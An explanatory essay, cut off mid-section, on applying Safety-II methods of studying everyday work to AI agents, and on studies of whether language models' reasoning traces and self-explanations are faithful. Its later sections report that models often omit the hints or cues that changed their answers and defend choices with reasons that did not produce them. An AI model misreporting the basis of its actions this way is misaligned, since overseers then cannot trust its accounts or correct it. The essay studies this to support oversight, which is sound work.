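# Learning from normal work when the work is done by AI systems

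## Safety-II and the problem that AI workers pose for it

Safety-II is a school of safety research that studies how everyday work succeeds. Its researchers watch people such as nurses and air traffic controllers do their jobs, and ask them why they did a task one way today and another way yesterday. The answers show where the work differs from the written procedure and how people still get good results.

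AI systems now do some of this ordinary work. They respond to alarms in software companies, look for the fault, and sometimes repair it without human involvement. An AI system can explain what it did, but there are reasons to doubt that its explanation matches what drove its behavior. This is a problem for a method that relies heavily on asking the worker. How much of the method still works depends on whether other evidence, such as logs or repeated experiments, can supply what a person would have told the researcher.

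### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out the Safety-II position for health care. It was inspired by EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper of the same title on European air traffic management.

Safety-I is the view, which most people already hold, that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. In this view, accidents have causes, so investigators look for the cause and the organization removes it or puts a barrier in its way. Safety-II is the view that a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, which means it can function as required when conditions vary.

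Safety-I and Safety-II differ in which events people study, even though lowering the failure rate always raises the success rate. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. Regulators demand reports on the one failure, and researchers fill databases and conferences with such failures, but hardly anyone collects information on the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate in hospitals higher, at a few percent of hospitalized patients and up to 10 percent on some counts, but successes still far outnumber failures. Safety-I also has a measurement problem. A year without accidents produces no data, so a safety department has trouble showing that its work achieved anything.

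The two views also differ over the worker. Under Safety-I, humans are mostly a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system, whereas under Safety-II that variability is what lets the system cope when conditions change.

Hollnagel and colleagues think that most adverse events are simple enough for Safety-I's methods and that organizations should combine Safety-I with Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The contrast between the two views still makes clear what an organization would have to do under Safety-II.

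### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is work as designers, managers and regulators believe it happens or should happen, while work-as-done is what actually happens. The two diverge partly because people far from the front line hear about the work late and at second or third hand, so the procedures they write are always incomplete and often wrong.

Following the procedures to the letter may not be possible. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of clinical guidelines for common complaints such as headache or asthma, which can run to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for every such patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies formally in force.

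So people adjust, which in this literature means changing how they do a task to fit the conditions of the moment. They do this to create or preserve the conditions that the work needs, to make up for a lack of time, materials or information, or to avoid situations that they know to be harmful. Their adjustments are usually good enough, but they are approximate, because the shortage that makes an adjustment necessary also prevents anyone from working out a perfect one.

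Hollnagel and colleagues' central claim in Safety-II is that success and failure both come from these adjustments. Safety-I treats them as separate processes, in which things go right when people follow the procedure and wrong when something breaks. A shortcut that gets a hospital ward through a normal Tuesday can combine badly with other people's shortcuts on Wednesday and harm a patient. The same shortcut had probably worked many times before and will work many times again. An organization therefore cannot prevent accidents simply by forbidding adjustments, since it would lose the successes as well.

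If the claim is true, outcomes are also harder to explain, because some of the conditions behind them exist only briefly, such as a nurse's headache or a staff celebration for the wedding of a doctor's daughter. These conditions have gone by the time an investigator arrives, so the investigator has to infer them.

### Frequent events before severe ones

Hollnagel and colleagues advise organizations to break from habit and choose what to study by how often it happens, ahead of how bad it was.

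Investigators have limited time and tend to spend it on the worst incidents, assuming without saying so that more severe events have more to teach. The paper calls this a mistake. Preventing one large accident saves more money than preventing one small one, but that doesn't mean the large accident teaches more, and small problems that recur may cost more in total. Rare disasters are hard to explain and hard to do anything about, whereas frequent events are small, and the side effects of changing them are easier to foresee. The paper therefore recommends that organizations look for patterns across many ordinary events and spend less effort analyzing single severe ones. It also cautions that people who study success must stay alert to the possibility of failure, or they will end up confirming what they hoped to find.

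This advice assumes that we can understand why and how frequent events happen, which the paper gives as one reason they are easy to manage. That is plausible when the person who did the work can explain it, but much less so otherwise, because a success looks the same from outside whether the person followed the procedure or quietly worked around it. The chart of a patient who went home well may not record the adjustment that made this possible. The paper therefore tells safety managers to leave their desks and visit practitioners (the people who do the frontline work), and interviews and observation became the standard tools.

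### Parts that function or fail, people who adapt

Hollnagel and colleagues describe technical components as "bimodal", meaning that each one either functions or has failed, perhaps with some degraded states in between. When a component fails, someone replaces it. They consider this view valid for machines but meaningless for people, whose performance is sometimes better and sometimes worse but never stops altogether, and who can't be swapped out like parts.

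In the Safety-II account, technology can run by itself only as long as designers have specified its surroundings completely and nothing unexpected happens. Otherwise, people handle the variation that the machine cannot. Its proponents cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate human operators still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

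This premise also determines whom to study. A researcher can learn how an infusion pump works by reading the design documents and testing the pump, but has to ask the nurses how the ward works, because they do the adapting.

This division was reasonable in 2015. Machines could already adjust themselves in a limited sense, as a thermostat does, but they followed rules that an engineer had written and another engineer could look up.

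### AI agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Engineers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because the model can only output text, developers let it act by surrounding it with a harness, software that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and memory. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that fetches the last hour of error messages, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through many such rounds. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one task.

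Agents do a substantial amount of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. People still steered much of that work. Over the preceding six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In software operations, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent was handling thousands of production alerts a day, and that at one customer it dealt with half of all incidents from beginning to end. They were announcing a product, so that customer is presumably one of the better cases.

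An agent is a technical component. Its operators can stop it, copy it, or put a different model into the same harness, and a hospital can't do any of these with a nurse. But an agent also adapts, in ways no engineer specified. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes investigating an alarm as knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first, with each answer determining the next query. This means nobody can write the sequence down beforehand.

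There is also some experimental evidence of adaptation. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents in 120 runs in which difficulties accumulated.

At first the agents mostly tried to recover by themselves, but later they relied more on people. They also went from adapting within the task to reframing it and shifting the boundaries of their own role. Safety-II researchers would recognize this from human work, although here the difficulties were part of a test. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats the ability to make new plans where no established policy exists as something to measure. One of its metrics is the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from early errors or ambiguities without help, but this doesn't measure how the agent recovers.

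Agents also don't fail the way parts do. Rachleff and colleagues write that agents still tend to stop at the first plausible cause of a problem, so an engineer has to tell them to investigate further. An agent that stops early has done a mediocre job, as a tired engineer might, but nothing has broken.

Developers are also giving agents more room to adapt. Rachleff and colleagues recall that companies in their field used to compensate for weak models with essay-length prompts and runbooks (written instructions for handling known operational problems). As the models improved, these instructions began to get in the way, and developers started cutting them. In Safety-II terms, less of the work is laid down in advance as work-as-imagined, and the agent decides more of it while working.

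An organization could ignore all this, treat the agent as a component, and count how often it passes or fails. This is worth doing, and many organizations don't yet do it. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reported on a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. But a pass rate is a Safety-I measure and leaves out how the agent succeeded.

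### The slow database

In an invented example, a company keeps an AI agent on call, so automatic alerts about its live systems go to the agent first. One night an alert arrives because a database is slow. The runbook's instruction for this alert is to restart the database. The agent waits six minutes and then restarts it. The database recovers, and no customer notices. A backup was running at the time, but nobody knows whether that is why the agent waited.

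The details are plausible. Somarouthu describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and an agent that had a diagnosis ready by 2:46. A human engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Some companies give agents more autonomy. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In it, 56% of respondents already let certain changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were working to permit this within a year. The figure was 75% in July, so confidence may be falling.

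A one-line runbook is also realistic. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the troubleshooting guides that database engineers at Microsoft rely on. The guides are laborious to maintain, go out of date as the databases change, and miss the many rare kinds of failure. Much of the remaining knowledge is in scattered documents and senior engineers' experience.

Safety-I gives no reason to investigate this event, since nothing went wrong, but it is the kind of event Safety-II is meant to study. It is small, similar events probably happen every week, and work-as-done differed from work-as-imagined by six minutes. If a human engineer had waited, a colleague could have asked her about it the next day. She might have said she saw the backup and did not want to interrupt it, and the team could then have added a line to the runbook.

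For the agent, several explanations fit the same six minutes. It may have found the backup and held off, or it may have spent the time on queries unrelated to the backup. The harness may also have imposed a delay before any restart, in which case the model adjusted nothing. The right response depends on the explanation. If the agent was avoiding the backup, the runbook needs a new line. If the timing was luck, the team has a problem it hasn't noticed, because the next restart may land in the middle of a backup.

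Whether the wait is good depends on the circumstances. On a busy afternoon, customers could complain about six more minutes with a slow database, and an incident review would then list the agent's delay among the causes. To judge the wait, the team needs to know what the agent was responding to, but by morning the backup has finished and the database looks normal. What could an organization learn from this success, and from whom?

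## What interviews and observation reveal about everyday work

Suppose a human engineer had waited six minutes before restarting the slow database. A researcher who only asked her why would probably get one sentence. Since the 1980s, researchers have used interviews in which they take a person back through an episode several times and ask different questions each time. The best known is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed with fire commanders for the US Army. It predates Safety-II, but it shows how much a good interviewer can learn from a practitioner.

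### The critical decision method

Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe an interview procedure in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. The interviewer helps the practitioner choose an episode, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. The practitioner then tells the whole story with hardly any interruption. People cooperate more because the interviewer listens rather than interrogates.

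The interviewer and the practitioner then go through the story again to build a timeline of what happened, how long it took and what information was available at each moment. This clears up inconsistencies and helps the practitioner remember details they left out the first time.

Once the timeline is complete, the interviewer looks for decision points, which are moments when another person might have acted differently, even if the practitioner never thought of the alternative. At each one, the interviewer asks what the practitioner noticed, what she was trying to achieve, what else she could have done and why she didn't do it. The answers can be very concrete. Fire commanders talked about the color of the smoke, which they used to judge how hot the fire was, and about how a roof was built, which affected whether they could send people onto it.

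In the what-if questions, the interviewer asks, for example, what might have happened if the commander had not acted, or where a novice would have gone wrong. Klein and MacGregor found the first question especially useful because the answer showed what the commander had expected to happen, and so why he acted.

One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness and realized it wouldn't work. He then rejected a second standard piece of equipment, thought through how a ladder belt would work, and used it. He never compared the three side by side. Klein and MacGregor think experienced people usually decide this way, by recognizing a situation as typical, thinking of the typical response, and, if there is time, imagining carrying it out before they commit to it.

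If that is right, many everyday decisions involve no rejected option, and asking about alternatives only reveals what somebody else might have done. Fast recognition is also hard to put into words. Klein and MacGregor report that they had particular trouble finding out which cues had triggered it, and did better when the commander had time to deliberate.

This matters for Safety-II because so much routine work is fast recognition. The method is also meant for non-routine events that call for expertise, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Klein's website. A shortened version in Hoffman's (2005) *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* suits everyday work better. It starts from the practitioner's most recent problem, however ordinary. The interviewer drafts a timeline, has the practitioner correct it, and then asks where she got each piece of information and whether she had to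 modify the official guidance. In another of Hoffman's templates, the interviewer asks directly about times when she improvised or trusted her own judgment over the equipment.

### Watching the work and drawing a model of it

Hoffman tells of a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on buildings downtown. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No procedure would contain this rule. An observer in her office would have seen her look out of the window, but would have had to ask what she was looking for. In an interview held somewhere else, she might never have thought to mention the window, so researchers often combine interviews with observation.

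*Coming to Grips*, a study of how nurses on a neurological ward deal with restless and confused patients, explains one way to analyze field notes from observation. The researchers mark the actions and events in their notes, group the related ones, write each activity as a verb, and work out how the activities depend on each other. The result is a model in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the main modeling tool of Safety-II.

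Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, explains how to build one. The analyst lists the functions, meaning the things that have to happen for the work to get done, and describes each through up to six aspects. For the restart in the invented database example, the aspects might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | "To restart the database" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | An alert that the database is slow |
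| Output | The result | A database that runs at normal speed |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | No backup in progress |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | An engineer with access to the system |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The runbook |
| Time | Any constraint on when or how long | Before customers notice |

A useful rule is that every input, precondition, resource, control and time must be the output of some other function. Hollnagel demonstrates this with instant noodles. The cook has to wait two to three minutes, but none of the six functions in the first version of the model has that time as an output, so the analyst has to add another, "to read the instructions."

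For the database, the team applies the same rule by looking for the function that establishes that no backup is running. The runbook contains no such function. If the engineer checks for a backup out of habit, she is supplying the precondition herself, and the team learns this only by asking or watching her.

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. The analyst considers how much each function varies in practice and whether the variations could combine. A backup that sometimes runs late is harmless on most nights, and so is an engineer who restarts quickly, but together they could corrupt the backup. This is an example of functional resonance, in which several small adjustments coincide and produce an effect out of proportion to any of them. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to dampen the harmful variation and encourage the useful kind.

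FRAM organizes knowledge about work but doesn't collect it. The couplings in a FRAM model come largely from people's experience with the system, so poor interviews will produce a poor model, even if the diagram looks thorough.

### Blood thinners in two Dutch hospitals

In *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025) applied the method to normal work in the cardiovascular surgery departments of two Dutch academic hospitals. They chose the management of blood thinners around an operation, a risky task that involves many different staff.

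They first modeled work-as-imagined from local and national guidelines, which gave twelve main steps. Then they interviewed eight professionals in each hospital, including surgeons, anesthetists, nurses and planners, about what they actually did. They drew a model from each interview, merged these into one model per hospital, and asked two professionals at each hospital to check it. Focus groups discussed how the work described in the interviews differed from the guidelines and suggested improvements, some of which the hospitals tried for six weeks.

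The interviews and focus groups revealed problems that the guidelines did not show. Staff entered information about blood thinners in different places in the electronic record, where colleagues could not find it. Patients' medication changed between the first consultation and admission. At one hospital, it was unclear whether the surgeon or the anesthetist was responsible for the decision. In response, both hospitals began holding a meeting about each patient a week before surgery, and pharmacy assistants began calling patients a week ahead instead of the day before.

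Staff at the first hospital liked the changes, but those at the second were less convinced. A surgeon there explained that the doctors had discovered that the planner, who scheduled operations, was already monitoring the medication closely, so the meeting added little. The planner said that blood thinners were not really her responsibility but that she felt responsible anyway.

The study also shows how laborious this is. The clinicians found the FRAM diagrams confusing, so the researchers had to redraw them as something close to a flowchart. They also narrowed the twelve steps to four and left out the later stages of FRAM, which deal with variability. They relied on people's accounts of the work and did not observe it. The meetings led to changes in patients' medication lists, which the researchers call promising, but six weeks in two departments can't show whether fewer patients came to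 harm.

### What practitioners' accounts yield

Interviews and observation can recover five kinds of information that a record of the outcome leaves out. The on-call engineer could have supplied all of them:

- The cues she noticed. She saw on a status page that a backup was running.
- The goals that were in conflict. She wanted the database back quickly, but she also wanted a usable backup in the morning.
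- The options she rejected. She could have stopped the backup or called a colleague, and thought that neither was worth it for a few minutes' delay.
- The conditions under which her adjustment would fail. Waiting made sense at night with a backup that was nearly done. She would not have waited on a busy afternoon.
- What she knew about her colleagues. Perhaps the person who schedules the backups often starts them late, or the night shift never reads the status page.

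The fourth item is probably the most valuable for safety, because a team that copies the wait without knowing its limits will eventually wait when it shouldn't. It is also the hardest to learn any other way, since it concerns situations that haven't occurred. The fifth is easy to overlook, but in the Dutch study it was what the doctors discovered about the planner, and it changed their view of whether they needed the new meeting.

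### Whether people know their own reasons

All of this assumes that the engineer's account is true, but psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about what caused their own choices.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all denied it. In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide," but they said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

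Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly don't observe the causes of their choices, and instead work out a plausible cause afterward, as a stranger would. In several of the experiments, outsiders who guessed what would influence a participant gave much the same answers as the participants.

Later experiments on "choice blindness" showed that people can explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they gave reasons for the choice, and some mentioned features that only the wrong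 face had, such as earrings. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that accuracy depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what they were paying attention to, ideally by thinking aloud while they work or by recalling it immediately afterward. Asking why they did something makes them add an inference. If they never paid attention to the real influence, they can't recall it, so they guess. This fits the stocking example, because the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers' choices. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they plan to do, so the two sides disagree less than it first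 seems.

By this standard, interviewers using the critical decision method are right to establish what the person saw and did before asking for reasons. The delay before the interview is a weakness, though. Klein and MacGregor found that memory for critical incidents seemed good even after a year, but those incidents were vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and people had discussed them since. An engineer is unlikely to remember six quiet minutes that well.

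There is some evidence that skilled interviewing helps. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the swapped-photograph experiment, but an expert interviewer first guided some participants through a description of how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. This doesn't prove that their reasons were correct, but it suggests that the failures in the earlier experiments were partly due to how participants were questioned.

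What-if questions are a special case because the engineer can't answer them by recalling what happened. When she says she would not wait on a busy afternoon, she is predicting from her general knowledge of the work. Her colleagues can dispute the prediction, and the team can check it against what she does the next time it is busy.

People may also know the truth but keep it to themselves. Hoffman points out that much of what experts know involves doing things they are not supposed to do. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another in public. An engineer will say less about ignoring runbooks to an interviewer who reports to the engineer's manager.

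### The case against studying success

Even accurate accounts might not make anyone safer. Leveson, a safety engineer whose complaint about the label "Safety-I" came up earlier, makes a broader case in the 2026 version of her paper. Her alternative is to identify hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm) and design the system so it can't enter them.

Leveson's most serious argument is that a good outcome doesn't show how close the work came to failure. She cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Hospitals used it hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with gradual changes in how the operator worked, led to a massive overdose. A researcher who studied the earlier treatments would have found competent people getting good results. Leveson draws on Jens Rasmussen's idea that people under pressure to be efficient drift toward the boundary of safe behavior. They can't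 see the boundary, and may cross it without harm and so learn that the shortcut is fine.

This seems right, and interviews don't solve the problem. Asking practitioners what-if questions reveals where they believe the boundary is, and they may be wrong. The Therac-25 operators could not have described a flaw they didn't know about, so somebody had to look for it in the design.

Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague to measure. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while polluting its surroundings. She doubts that investigators need to study why things normally go right, since designers and trainers already know. For example, drivers usually stop in time because they press the brake, so after a crash investigators should ask why this driver didn't.

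The argument about the driver is much weaker in a hospital. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe an experienced secretary who used her own checklist to go over patients' blood thinners before surgery. If a plan looked unusual, she phoned the physician to ask whether it was deliberate. This was not formally her job, and nobody had designed the check, so only she could have explained how it helped keep patients safe. The same is true of the planner in the Dutch study.

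One of Leveson's cases supports both sides. A nurse had never given a particular drug before a certain kind of surgery, and this had never done any harm. Then the hospital introduced a new procedure that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, and everyone assumed that someone else was giving it. The drug was missed three times before investigators used Leveson's methods to find out why. Past success had misled everyone, as Leveson would expect. But interviews about an ordinary day might also have shown that nobody had the job of giving the drug.

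Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II but find many problems with it in practice. Researchers have produced many detailed descriptions of work-as-done but few tested improvements. FRAM offers little guidance on turning a description into a change, and following the advice to dampen variability can lead to the same rules and barriers that Safety-II was meant to question.

One proposal is to add Safety-II to what hospitals already do. Checklists and standard routines suit repetitive, predictable work, while staff need more freedom with complicated patients. Hospitals can't study every normal day, so they could start with topics already flagged in incident reviews and ask what was ordinary about the case. The meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications could also cover patients who faced similar risks and did well. This is sensible and much cheaper than a separate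 program, but it gives up some of the original ambition, since people would again choose what to study based on failures.

### Evidence that it improves outcomes

The evidence from health care is thin so far. Verhagen and colleagues found few studies that had developed and tested an intervention based on Safety-II, and instead reinterpret some well-known successes. The Michigan Keystone project, for example, reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist, a supply cart and a change in culture, and teams had to adapt the checklist to their own wards. One can see this as closing the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, but the project did not test that idea, and other explanations fit equally well.

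They also question whether counts of adverse events suit Safety-II, and suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding. Those abilities are worth assessing, but if studying everyday work makes hospitals safer, fewer patients should eventually be harmed. In 2021, Van Dijk and colleagues published a plan for the kind of trial that could settle this, in which hospitals adopt FRAM at staggered times so that researchers can compare results before and after.

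Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, provide better evidence for a narrower claim. They studied soldiers practicing navigation. After each day of training, some soldiers reviewed only their failures, while others reviewed their successes as well. The second group improved more, which counts against the management scholar Russell Ackoff's claim, quoted by Leveson, that all learning comes from mistakes. However, the soldiers had clear scores and could try again the next day, advantages that a hospital trying to prevent rare disasters lacks.

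### The standard for a substitute

The practitioner's account is fallible, but it is usable because other people can test it. Nobody should expect a replacement for it to be infallible either.

An interviewer who notices a gap in the engineer's timeline can ask her about it, and her colleagues can say whether they also wait for backups. Luijcks and colleagues made this kind of check by merging separate accounts and asking staff to correct the result. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients*, a FRAM study of three hospital departments, combined interviews with documents, direct observation and feedback sessions so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's account alone.

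A record of behavior can also contradict her. If she says she waited because of the backup, her computer's history may show whether she opened the status page before the wait or only afterward. Nisbett and Wilson detected their shoppers' errors in the same way, by comparing what they said with what they had done. Any other source of evidence about an AI agent's six minutes has to meet the same standard. It should supply as many of the five kinds of information as possible, and there must be an independent way to find out when it is wrong.

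## How far an AI system's explanation of its own decision can be trusted

The simplest way to find out why the agent waited six minutes is to ask it. It will answer immediately, and the answer will probably sound right. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right, and faithful if it reflects what drove the decision. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which gives reasons for things, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any action.

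### Three texts that people call the explanation

People use the word "explanation" for three different texts, which are easy to confuse because they come from the same model and read alike.

The reasoning trace is text that the model generates for its own use before it answers or acts. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence what the model does next. The nearest human equivalent is thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered one of the better kinds of verbal report.

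A same-session explanation is the model's reply when someone asks about one of its actions while the session is still open. The model's input still contains the task, the tool results and its own earlier messages. It may also contain the reasoning trace, which some harnesses remove.

An explanation requested later, perhaps the next morning, comes from a new session. The model retains nothing from the earlier session, so someone has to give it the log. It then works out what probably happened, as any engineer could from the same log. The company may have switched to another model overnight, and the new model would answer just as readily.

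An explanation that a model gives in a later session may be a good analysis of the log, but it isn't a first-hand account of the decision. An explanation given in the same session is harder to classify, because its status depends on whether the model has any access to its earlier internal states beyond the text in its context. Most of the experiments test reasoning traces and explanations given with the answer or soon afterward, so they cover the cases where explanations are more likely to be accurate.

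### Planted hints

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's decision, so researchers test its explanations by adding a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried it on reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. According to the summary of their results in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted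 the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

Those two percentages describe old models, and newer work gives a wider range. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged a hint about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time.

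In an older study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The study covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern is common, a model's account will be least complete when a cue helped it succeed. This would be a particular problem for Safety-II, which is meant to study those cases.

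All these percentages depend on how researchers measure faithfulness. Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues also found that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially (*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, 2026). According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), no gold standard exists to settle such disagreements, so every measure is a proxy.

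The reasoning trace usually reveals more than the final answer does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 responses in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested:

| Where the hint appears | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Both trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93% of its traces. A team that saves only an agent's final message could therefore lose most of what the agent wrote about its reasons.

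Young counted keywords such as "professor" or "pattern," a crude method that treats a trace as an acknowledgment even if it mentions the professor only to dismiss him. Some of the models would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, so the hint had no influence for them to acknowledge.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

An on-call agent usually gets its cues from the results of querying a monitoring system, not from a remark in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects how faithfully a model explains its decision.

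In one study, 15 open-weight models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included a cue to the user's own views, placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both places. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. When the answer matched the user's side, another model checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

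All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. In the database example, the agent would learn of a backup in the least favorable form, as a raw status line in a tool result.

Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces became less complete for cues in the user's message. So adding a line to the agent's instructions probably won't solve the problem.

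A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also read the transcripts and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. Given one answer that followed the cue and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning trace helped slightly when the cue was in the user's message but made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool.

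There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to operations work. First, the model might have given an answer that matches the user's politics even without the cue. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't prove that the cue caused any particular answer. If cues in tool results have less influence, the traces would have less to record. Second, training may discourage models from writing that they are adapting a political answer to please someone, and nothing similar applies to decisions about a database backup.

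### Asking the model why

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested same-session explanations. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included Einstein in over 99% of their answers.

The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. The reasons ranged from mild, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused his name, to extreme, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name now appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. This shows that the text in a trace can change what the model does, and isn't only commentary on a decision the model has already made.

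Next came the follow-up question: "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table gives the share of replies that acknowledged the planted reason:

| Model | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |

In the other replies, the models defended their choice with reasons that hadn't produced it, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. People did much the same in the choice-blindness experiments, although the choice they defended wasn't one they had made.

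The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the model had included Einstein and there was no omission to explain. The planted sentences also did not come from the model, and the extreme ones were absurd. Real reasons for waiting six minutes would be more ordinary and respectable, so the column for mild reasons is more relevant. Even in that column, the three models' results differ so much that a team would have to test its own model.

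### Testing explanations by prediction

Tests that use planted hints are also limited because they can show that an explanation left something out, but reveal little about whether the reasons it does give are useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that these tests are becoming less effective, because they depend on hints influencing models, and newer models are influenced less often.

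Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a short description of a patient and predicts whether he has heart disease.
2. The researchers pick a second case from the same dataset that differs from the original in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol. They call this the counterfactual.
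3. A different model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

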